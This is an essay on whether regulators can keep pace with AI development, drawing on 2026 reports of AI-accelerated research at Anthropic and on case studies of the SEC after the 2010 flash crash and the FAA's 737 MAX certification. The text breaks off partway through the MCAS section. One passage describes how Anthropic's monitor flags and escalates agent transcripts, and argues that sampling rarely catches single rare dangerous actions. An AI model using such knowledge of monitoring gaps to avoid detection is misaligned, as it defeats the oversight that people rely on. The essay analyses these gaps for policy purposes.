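# Can regulatory capacity grow as fast as the AI systems it oversees?

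## What regulatory capacity is and how fast the AI industry is growing

Regulatory capacity is what an overseer can find out, judge and enforce, given its staff, skills, money, information, tools and legal powers. The overseer may be a ministry, an independent agency or a government testing institute. Its workload is the amount of checking it needs to do, which depends on the industry's size, complexity and rate of change. When workload grows faster than capacity, the overseer checks less of what it should or relies more on what the industry tells it. Regulators of securities trading, aviation, banking, medicines and nuclear power have all faced this problem, and some fell badly behind while others caught up. The problem is acute in artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models now use those models to speed up work on the next ones.

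Headcount is the easiest part of regulatory capacity to measure, but it is a poor guide on its own. Inspectors also need the expertise to judge a firm's code and the legal right to demand it, or they will see only what the firm chooses to show them. When they find a fault, they need the power to penalize the firm. Money matters mainly because it pays for other parts of capacity. An agency that almost entirely lacks any one of these parts can regulate very little, even if the others are strong. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes the legal scholar Gary Marchant as arguing in 2020 that existing agencies lack the legal authority, expertise and resources to regulate any emerging technology comprehensively, "even if they wanted to". A bigger budget could add expertise and resources, but not legal authority.

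Tools are the part of regulatory capacity that outsiders most easily overlook. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, rates a model by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks it can complete. *When AI builds itself*, an account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. METR had the model and the skill to test it, but its existing tasks were too short to find the model's limit.

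### Why overseers fall behind

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and agencies that govern it. The name owes much to Marchant, who teaches law at Arizona State University, and is the subtitle of Marchant and Allenby's 2011 essay collection, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant's own chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), describes technologies that develop ever faster while legislatures are gridlocked, regulation ossifies and courts move very slowly. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules, and others escape meaningful oversight. Obsolete rules need revision, while problems that escape oversight may need a new statute and perhaps a new agency.

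Evidence about a new technology also arrives late, so writing rules faster would not be enough. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) discusses what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, but waiting may leave people exposed to harm.

Firms hold much of the missing evidence. Information asymmetry means that a firm knows things about its product that the overseer does not know and cannot easily check. A small example is Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which had a public and a private version. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and allowed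 that the true figure might plausibly exceed it; METR, which read both, calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but METR judged that it understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, a judgement that readers of the public version had no means of reaching.

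A regulator that is short of staff or knowledge can delegate checks to people whom the regulated firm employs or pays. This is attractive because those people already understand the product and have access to it, but they also depend on the firm for their living.

Low capacity can lead to delegation and, separately, to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Dickinson cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Dickinson adds that agencies without expertise must go to the industry's experts for guidance. Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, because an official who cannot judge a technical claim will tend to accept the account of whoever can explain it, and that person usually works for the firm.

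### The ratio of workload to capacity

A regulator's workload can quickly outgrow its staff. If workload grows by a factor *w* each year and staff by a factor *s*, then after *t* years each employee faces (*w*/*s*)^*t* times the original work. For example, if workload doubles every year and staff grow by 20%, then after three years workload has risen eightfold and staff by a factor of 1.2^3, or about 1.73, so each employee faces about 4.6 times the original work. An agency that began with 100 fully occupied people would then have 173 people and enough work for 800.

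There are four ways to close such a gap: more staff, more output per employee, rules that need less checking, or a slower industry.

If the agency relied on hiring alone, its staff would have to double every year for as long as its workload did. If staff growth stays at 20%, output per employee has to rise by 67% a year. That is a lot for an office whose work is reading, interviewing and judging, although AI might supply some of the increase. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes propose that agencies hire AI engineers to work beside their lawyers and let AI agents make the first assessment of licence and permit applications. Both work for Norm Ai, an AI company, so they have an interest in the idea, but frontier developers already use automation in a similar way to monitor their own systems. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*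 (2026), a Chinese news account of figures that Anthropic released in September, reports that the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity each week and escalates the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers. Reviewers can manage 50 transcripts a week, but a serious case that the software ranks low may never reach them.

AI may also not yet be able to replace the staff. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

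Several kinds of rules need less checking. Xavier favours "if-then" triggers, which start stricter review only when a model shows a certain capability or a certain pattern of incidents appears. An agency can then save its effort for the cases that need it, though someone still has to watch for the trigger. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, argues for soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and standards that the state does not directly enforce. He concedes that it is far from perfect but considers it better than the alternatives. Dickinson goes furthest, arguing that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that detailed technology rules would need, and that such rules tend to entrench the largest firms. He would rely on the general law of contract, fraud and injury, with judges adapting it case by case. This approach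 demands very little of a standing agency, but it acts mostly after the harm and requires a claimant to prove what happened inside a system that the defendant understands far better. The claimant therefore faces the information asymmetry that a regulator would otherwise face.

Slowing the industry would slow the growth of the regulator's workload. If workload grew by 40% a year instead of doubling, the agency in the example would face 1.6 times the original work per employee after three years, not 4.6. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown of this general kind on 12 September 2026 so that safety measures could catch up.

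### When a handful of firms make up the industry

The doubling assumed in the example may be too pessimistic for frontier AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and much of the work of supervision scales with the number of firms. An overseer has to learn each company's organisation, maintain contacts there and follow its safety procedures whether or not the company's revenue doubles.

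In a hypothetical case, supervising one developer takes 20 people regardless of what it releases, plus five for each major model it releases in a year. Five developers with two models each then require 150 people. If every developer doubles its output to four models, the requirement rises by a third, to 200. If each model also takes twice as much effort to examine, because the tests are longer and the model can do more things that need testing, the requirement rises to 300, double the original, and the advantage of having few firms disappears. The effort per model matters most in this example, and nobody publishes a figure for it.

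METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of what a few people can do. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a small team that spent 11 weeks on internal records and interviewed about 15 employees. At that pace, five such teams could visit five developers four times a year, but they would be answering only a narrow question about the speed of research. METR also came at Anthropic's invitation and had no rules to enforce.

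Sampling also helps when faults are fairly common. A random sample of 1,000 records estimates how common a fault is about equally well whether the firm holds a hundred thousand records or a hundred million, so an inspector need not read more as the firm's activity grows. But a sample of that size will usually miss rare events. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's real-time monitor examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked roughly one in 47,000. A random sample of 1,000 decisions would have about a 2% chance of containing a blocked one, and an inspector would need to draw some 140,000 to be 95% sure of seeing one. Sampling therefore saves the overseer much less work if the danger lies in a single very bad action.

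### The pace of AI development in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside estimate of how fast a frontier developer is progressing. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade. In other words, the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years.

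The number is less certain than it sounds, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Brinsa reports that this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later growth look faster by comparison. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build a model, as the cause. Its subjective guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

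None of this measures how much checking a regulator would have to do. An index of test scores can climb twice as fast while the number of models that need examining stays the same. Even a modest rise can pass the point where existing tests stop working, as happened with Mythos Preview, and the regulator then has to write a new set of tests.

Estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on what is measured, even within one company. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how this might fit with a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She reasons that progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if the growth of compute has not quickened, algorithms must improve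 two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Algorithmic ideas in turn need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace. The estimate depends on a very simple model, and she calls it very uncertain.

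The figures for code are even larger. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese brief on Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and each engineer added over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure who wrote the code and how much they wrote, which can differ greatly from productivity. An October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, contains a guess that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. The guess predates the models of 2026, but the objection to counting lines still applies. The 45-fold rise would greatly increase the work of a regulator who had to read every line, but might hardly affect one who tests the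 finished model.

Anthropic has tried to measure the automation of research more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. IT之家 explains that for the first measure, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was being done, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it with full autonomy. The increase is striking, but Claude models both did the work and graded how automated it was. Overseers can use the figure as a warning about where to look, because fewer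 employees can explain AI-led work to an inspector.

The interval between major releases is the closest thing regulators have to a measure they could plan around. The newsletter Understanding AI lists four landmark models: GPT-4 in March 2023, o1 in December 2024, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The gaps between them are 21, eight and six months. The list omits other leading models, such as GPT-5.2, which was only two months old when Opus 4.6 displaced it at the top of METR's ranking. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

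Release dates are also an imperfect measure. A company can split one advance into several launches, and more frequent releases can look like faster progress when nothing else has changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adjusts for this. Release dates also leave out models that a company uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of its speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

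How much a two-month interval matters depends on what the law requires the overseer to do. If every major release needs its own examination, and each one takes 11 weeks, as METR's did, the next model will be out before the report on the last one is finished. If the overseer instead had staff permanently inside the company, following models from the time employees first use them, the launch date would matter much less.

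## Securities regulators and high-frequency trading

American share trading shows what can happen to regulators when their industry speeds up. One federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees trading in shares and share options. Another, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), oversees futures, which are contracts to settle at a later date at a price fixed now. After prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes in May 2010, the agencies took nearly five months to publish a full explanation.

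### From trading floors to linked computers

For most of the twentieth century, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange matched buyers and sellers of the shares listed there. Electronic venues took much of that business in the 2000s, and the SEC's Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, linked the venues. Its Rule 611 makes them send an order to whichever venue shows the best price (XBRL International, *SEC moves to rescind core Regulation NMS rules*, 2026). The rule shaped the market for two decades because it let a small new exchange win orders by quoting a better price. The SEC proposed dropping it in June 2026.

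According to the SEC's 2010 concept release on market structure, the New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79% to 25% between January 2005 and October 2009. Daily trades in those companies rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million, and the average time to fill a small order dropped from 10.1 seconds to 0.7 seconds. The SEC's staff was no larger at the end of this period than at the start.

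High-frequency trading is computer trading that places and cancels orders within thousandths or millionths of a second. The firms trade with their own money, rent space for their servers inside the exchanges' data centres and try to end each day holding almost nothing. The practice has no legal definition, and the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, from June 2014, reports that some regulators complained that the lack of one made the market harder to understand. The Service's *High Frequency Trading*, from April 2016, puts the firms' share of American equity volume at roughly 55%.

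Many high-frequency trading firms are market makers, which offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference, called the spread. Others profit from small price gaps between venues. Regulators worry most about the more aggressive strategies. A firm may send out small orders to detect a large investor's buying and then buy first, or it may try to set off a price movement that it can exploit. The second practice can become spoofing, in which a trader misleads others by placing orders it intends to cancel.

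### The crash of 6 May 2010

Amid worry about Greek debt, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was already down 161 points by 2 p.m. that day, according to testimony by the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010). At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which the press soon identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

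The company left the selling to an algorithm. According to the agencies' joint report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), the algorithm was set to supply 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it sold faster when trading became busier.

High-frequency traders first bought some of the contracts, then began selling them, largely to one another. In the 14 seconds before the low point, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The high volume caused the algorithm to keep selling, although few new buyers had arrived. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts remained, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the price had fallen 5.1%.

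At that moment the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, without any official taking part in the decision. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%.

Individual shares had no such pause. Traders who profit from gaps between markets had already carried the selling from futures into shares, and many automated firms then withdrew. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that about two billion shares changed hands between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 prices. Some of the rest traded at a penny or at $100,000 because orders met "stub quotes", which market makers had posted only to satisfy a duty to quote some price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

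### Five months to explain 36 minutes

The agencies published preliminary findings on 18 May, twelve days after the crash, and their full report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) notes that the preliminary report ran to 151 pages and drew on price and volume data for more than 19 billion shares.

Gensler (2023), who chaired the CFTC in 2010 and later the SEC, recalled that regulators had no consolidated order data readily available during the crash. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the records they had instead. The main tool for asking brokers about trades was the "blue sheet", named after the paper forms it replaced in the late 1980s. It covered completed trades but not orders, changes or cancellations, and in 2010 it did not give the time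 of a trade. The industry's self-regulator, FINRA, kept a fuller record, but then mainly for shares listed on Nasdaq. The options exchanges kept another. Staff had to join these records by hand, which was slow and produced errors.

The CFTC had a much easier task with the E-mini because a single exchange ran the whole market. The exchange's data identified the account behind every trade and put the trades in order within each second. The SEC's difficulty therefore came at least as much from trading being spread across venues as from its speed.

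CME and Waddell & Reed both rejected the emphasis on one seller. In a reply that the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reposted, CME said the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were being filled. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed said it believed it was one of about 250 firms trading the E-mini during the sell-off. These figures are hard to dispute, but a share of volume can understate a seller's effect. If much of the volume is fast traders passing the same contracts around, 9% of it can be a far larger share of what real buyers are willing to take. The joint report also found that no other trader had changed its E-mini position by as much in a single day that year.

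The role of high-frequency traders was also in dispute. Kirilenko, who had worked full time at the CFTC, and his co-authors compared 6 May with the three days before it. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on the same research, counts 16 high-frequency traders among the 15,422 traders active in the E-mini that day. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts on offer at each price before slower traders could. This practice is profitable and mostly harmless in a calm market, but it makes a falling market fall faster.

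Others blamed bad market data. James Angel, a finance professor, told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that it had worsened the crash because firms that buy on the dips need reliable prices. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that the New York exchange's public quotes in 1,665 securities ran at least five seconds late for more than five minutes.

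In April 2015, American prosecutors and the CFTC charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing the E-mini on many days, including the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders mattered on 6 May, but the agency with the better data had missed a manipulator who was active that afternoon, and the joint report did not mention him.

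The CFTC also made it harder for researchers to check its account. Kirilenko and colleagues write that the agency shut off academic access to the data after their first results appeared, so they could not estimate what fast trading cost the market makers. The agency did not authorise public distribution of their revised paper until February 2014.

### MIDAS

The SEC made its quickest improvement in data by buying MIDAS (Market Information Data Analytics System) from Tradeworx, a company that itself did high-frequency trading. SEC staff began using the system in January 2013. It takes in the data feeds that exchanges sell to fast traders, which at the start amounted to about a billion records a day, timestamped to the millionth of a second. Analysts who had struggled to piece together one afternoon of trading could now examine thousands of stocks over many months.

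MIDAS is good for studying the market but much less useful for catching violators, because it shows every order displayed on an exchange without showing who placed it. An analyst can see that someone cancelled 5,000 orders in a second, but cannot tell whether the same firm was selling elsewhere.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, was meant to identify traders across venues. The SEC proposed it three weeks after the crash, and in 2012 adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and FINRA to design, build and run it. Every broker and exchange that handles an order reports when the order is received, routed to another firm, changed, executed or cancelled. A central database links these reports into a full history of the order. A customer code lets investigators follow one trader across several brokers.

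The SEC had delegated construction to more than 20 organisations, many of them competitors, which would have to pay for a tool to police themselves and their members. The SEC approved their plan only in November 2016. The organisations chose Thesys, an affiliate of Tradeworx, to build the system. Thesys missed the first deadline by a year, and in 2019 the exchanges replaced it with FINRA. Brokers began reporting in stages in 2020, and the operators declared the system complete on 15 July 2024.

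By 2025 the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) cost far more than planned. According to the SEC, the 2016 estimate was about $55.8 million a year, while the operators' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The industry had kept growing while the database was being built. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. The budget was about 4.4 times the estimate and the number of records about 10.5 times what was planned, so the cost of a million records fell from roughly $3.80 to $1.60. By that measure the database became much more efficient, but it still overran its budget because nobody had forecast the workload. The worst case was options quotes, which rose from 8.8 billion on a typical day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

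The SEC cut back some functions of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), whose 2026 budget is about $156 million. National Law Review's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* (2026) describes a further plan from the operators to save $55 million to $73 million a year.

Privacy objections have limited what the CAT can do. It was designed to hold customers' names, addresses and tax numbers, but critics feared both hackers and the government. The president of the American Securities Association, a trade group for smaller firms, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The SEC waived the collection of social security numbers in 2020 and of American customers' names and addresses in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent and allowed the operators to delete the data they had stored.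 An investigator can still follow a customer code through the market, but has to ask the broker whose code it is, often through the same blue sheets that the CAT was supposed to improve on.

The dispute over who pays for the database has gone on even longer. For years the exchanges covered the cost with loans to the company that runs it. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan to recover the money. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) quotes the brokers' main trade association as complaining that its members would bear over 80% of the cost. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, sued. A federal appeals court struck down the plan in July 2025 but, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025), suspended its decision so that the SEC could do a new economic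 analysis. The SEC approved a revised formula in March 2026, and opponents challenged it in court within days.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to end the arrangement by rescinding Rule 613, taking over the database and paying for it from annual congressional appropriations, which user fees on the industry would offset. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists Nasdaq, Citadel and FINRA among those that had supported funding by appropriation, and gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets also wants the SEC in charge but worries about funding, because the SEC itself concedes that the CAT may have to compete with the agency's other programmes if appropriations fall short.

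### The CFTC's abandoned rule

According to a 2016 survey by the Congressional Research Service, the CFTC tried to regulate trading algorithms directly with Regulation Automated Trading, which it proposed in November 2015. The rule would have required risk controls at exchanges, the large firms that clear trades, and trading firms. It would also have required firms with a direct electronic connection to an exchange to register with the agency.

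The proposal's clause on source code drew the most opposition. It would have required firms to keep their trading code available for the CFTC to inspect without a subpoena, and firms argued that a leak could destroy their business. The CFTC softened the clause in 2016, but the opposition continued, and in June 2020 it withdrew the proposal. That December it adopted principles that leave exchanges to write their own rules against disruption. The right to read code would have closed a gap in the agency's powers, but the CFTC may not have had enough people who could find a dangerous fault in a trading firm's code before it disrupted the market.

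### Limits that need little supervision

Other responses required far less of regulators. In June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial in which exchanges stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In late 2010 the exchanges banned stub quotes. From April 2013 a system called limit up-limit down replaced the simple pauses. Software calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades more than a set percentage away from it, usually 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. If the market stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The system prevents trades at the absurd prices of 2010 without needing an official to monitor the market.

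On 24 August 2015, when the Dow fell by more than 1,000 points in early trading, the price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities, according to SEC staff. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and with so many halts traders could not work out what the baskets were worth. The exchanges later changed how trading reopens after a halt. The bands remained a trial until the SEC made them permanent in 2019.

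Pre-trade checks apply before an order leaves the broker. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010 and in force from July 2011, requires a broker's systems to reject orders that exceed a preset financial limit or look like mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

A trading failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, showed a year later both why the rule was needed and where it could fail. The SEC described the failure in its enforcement order of October 2013. When Knight installed new software on the eight servers that routed its customers' orders, a technician failed to copy it to one of them. That server still held old, unused code, and a signal meant for the new program activated it. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the old code handled 212 small customer orders but could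 not track how much it had already bought or sold, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes Knight made four million trades in 154 shares and lost more than $460 million, which nearly destroyed the company.

An automatic limit would have stopped this almost at once. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. Its computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. A rule like this saves the regulator from watching every order, but someone still has to check that the limits are connected. At Knight, the SEC discovered the fault only after the loss.

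### What high-frequency trading costs investors

The best measurement of the harm from trading speed came from Britain. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied races in which several firms react to the same news and the fastest trades at an out-of-date price. Ordinary market data show only the winner, but the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, used its powers to obtain all the messages traders had sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data covered about 2.2 billion messages in the shares of the 350 largest companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The researchers counted a race when at least two firms tried to trade or cancel at the same price almost simultaneously and at least one failed.

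A typical FTSE 100 share had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. The most common length was between five and ten millionths of a second. Races made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The average race was worth only about £2, but together races cost investors around half a basis point of everything traded, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. The researchers estimated that a market design without races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%, and that races in shares were worth about $5 billion a year worldwide. Budish had an intellectual stake in the answer because he had already proposed such a design, in which trades take place in frequent auctions instead of continuously.

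The study needed a legal power to demand data, economists who knew what to ask for, and a single accurate clock, which the exchange had. It did not need a permanent surveillance system. The SEC's November 2026 proposal would let most brokers' clocks differ from federal time by up to 50 milliseconds, which is 5,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond race. A regulator can use records with that margin of error to trace an order, but not to determine which of two brokers was first in a race.

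There is good evidence that the same technology has saved investors more than this charge of half a basis point. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) used the New York exchange's staggered introduction of automatic quotes in 2003 to isolate the effect of algorithmic trading, and found that it narrowed spreads, especially in large companies. SEC staff reviewed the research in 2014 and concluded that passive strategies, such as market making, tended to reduce spreads and intraday price swings. The findings on aggressive strategies were mixed, and the staff warned that most of the data were old and covered only particular markets.

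Some of the rules that critics wanted after 2010 might have eliminated these savings. Several bills in Congress would have taxed each trade. Kirilenko and colleagues argued that fast traders would pass on the cost of taxes or message limits, and that the investors with the poorest technology would pay most of it. They preferred short trading pauses. In 2012 Canada's regulator began charging firms according to the number of messages they sent, and Malinova, Park and Riordan found that spreads widened as fast traders cut back. Competition also restrained the firms, which left less for regulators to do. Research cited by the Congressional Research Service shows that the firms' profits were shrinking by 2016.

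All this supports caution about restricting fast trading, but it does little to excuse the delay in collecting data. Collecting data restricts nobody's trading strategy, and it would have helped regulators judge the proposed restrictions. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was late mainly because of a failed contractor and a long dispute over funding.

### How long each gap stayed open

| What regulators lacked in May 2010 | Response | In effect | Time after the crash |
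|---|---|---|---|
| A pause when one share's price lurches | Five-minute halts | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Automatic checks on brokers' orders | Market access rule | July 2011 | 14 months |
| A fast way to study quotes on all exchanges | MIDAS | January 2013 | 2 years 8 months |
| A ban on trades at absurd prices | Price bands | April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
| A linked record of orders in shares and options | CAT | July 2024 | 14 years 2 months |
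| Customers' names in that record | Dropped from the CAT | – | Still open |
| Power to inspect futures traders' code on demand | CFTC proposal, withdrawn in 2020 | – | Still open |

The responses that took effect within three years were either instructions that firms and exchanges could program into their own systems or a product that the SEC could buy. The CAT, which took 14 years, required the regulated firms to jointly build a system that few of them wanted. Even now that it is finished, it covers only shares and options. The selling on 6 May 2010 began in a futures contract, so if the same thing happened today, the SEC would still have to get records of the first 13 minutes from the CFTC and match them with the CAT data.

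## The FAA and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

After the flash crash of May 2010, the SEC left the firms it regulates to build its main surveillance database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees civil aviation in the United States, delegates far more, letting aircraft makers' employees carry out most of the official checks on a new design. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX under this system on 8 March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157. In both crashes, new software on the 737 MAX had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Most of the FAA officials who might have questioned the design did not know how powerful that software was.

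### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An aircraft maker needs three kinds of approval. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate approves the factory's methods, and an airworthiness certificate clears each finished plane to fly.

To get a type certificate, an aircraft maker first agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply. It then writes certification plans explaining how it will use analysis, ground tests and flight tests to show that each system complies. The FAA decides which plans to review itself and which to hand to designees, people outside government who can make official findings on its behalf. The process took five years for the MAX. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), a review of the FAA's aircraft certification process, gives the usual range as five to eight years.

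The manufacturer also rates how severe the consequences would be if each system failed. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. No single fault is allowed to cause a catastrophe. The rating determines how much backup a system needs, and it often depends on an assumption about how quickly pilots will react.

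To certify the MAX, Boeing asked the FAA to amend the type certificate it had held for the 737 since 1967 instead of applying for a new one. This limited the review to the parts that had changed and anything those changes affected. Experts whom the Special Committee interviewed said a new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny. But a Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told a Senate committee that this was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid modern rules on cockpit alerts.

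The FAA has used designees for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries have similar systems. The FAA has far too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and a company's own specialists usually know its product best.

### Boeing takes over the designees

Until 2009, the FAA itself appointed the engineers who acted for it at Boeing. Boeing paid most of them, but each had an FAA contact who supervised their work and whom they could call with a problem.

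The FAA adopted the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) rule in 2005 and had fully introduced the system by 2009. The FAA now authorised the company, and Boeing chose and managed the employees, known as unit members, who made findings for the FAA. Boeing was in much the same position as an AI developer that tests its own models, except that Boeing's findings counted as the government's. The change was partly meant to reduce the number of questions reaching FAA specialists. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing managers and advisers now stood between the unit members and the FAA.

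An engineer who had worked under both the older designee system and Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) told *The Seattle Times* that designees in the older system "knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they did not decide as the FAA would. The engineer said this check no longer existed under ODA.

Boeing had about 1,500 unit members. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 employees by one official count from 2019, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. Later counts by the Transportation Department's inspector general put the staff at 42 and 47. The 2019 figures work out to about 33 unit members per FAA employee and 62 per engineer. The engineers also had to do the certification work that the FAA had kept. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the job.

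The FAA had been warned repeatedly that its oversight was too thin. In 2015 the inspector general reported that it had no sound way to work out how many people it needed to oversee ODA, and that its inspectors often found paperwork errors instead of serious hazards. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, three unions representing its staff objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60%.

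### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software meant to make the MAX handle like its predecessor. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when the plane was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It read the plane's angle to the air from only one of two sensors at a time, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

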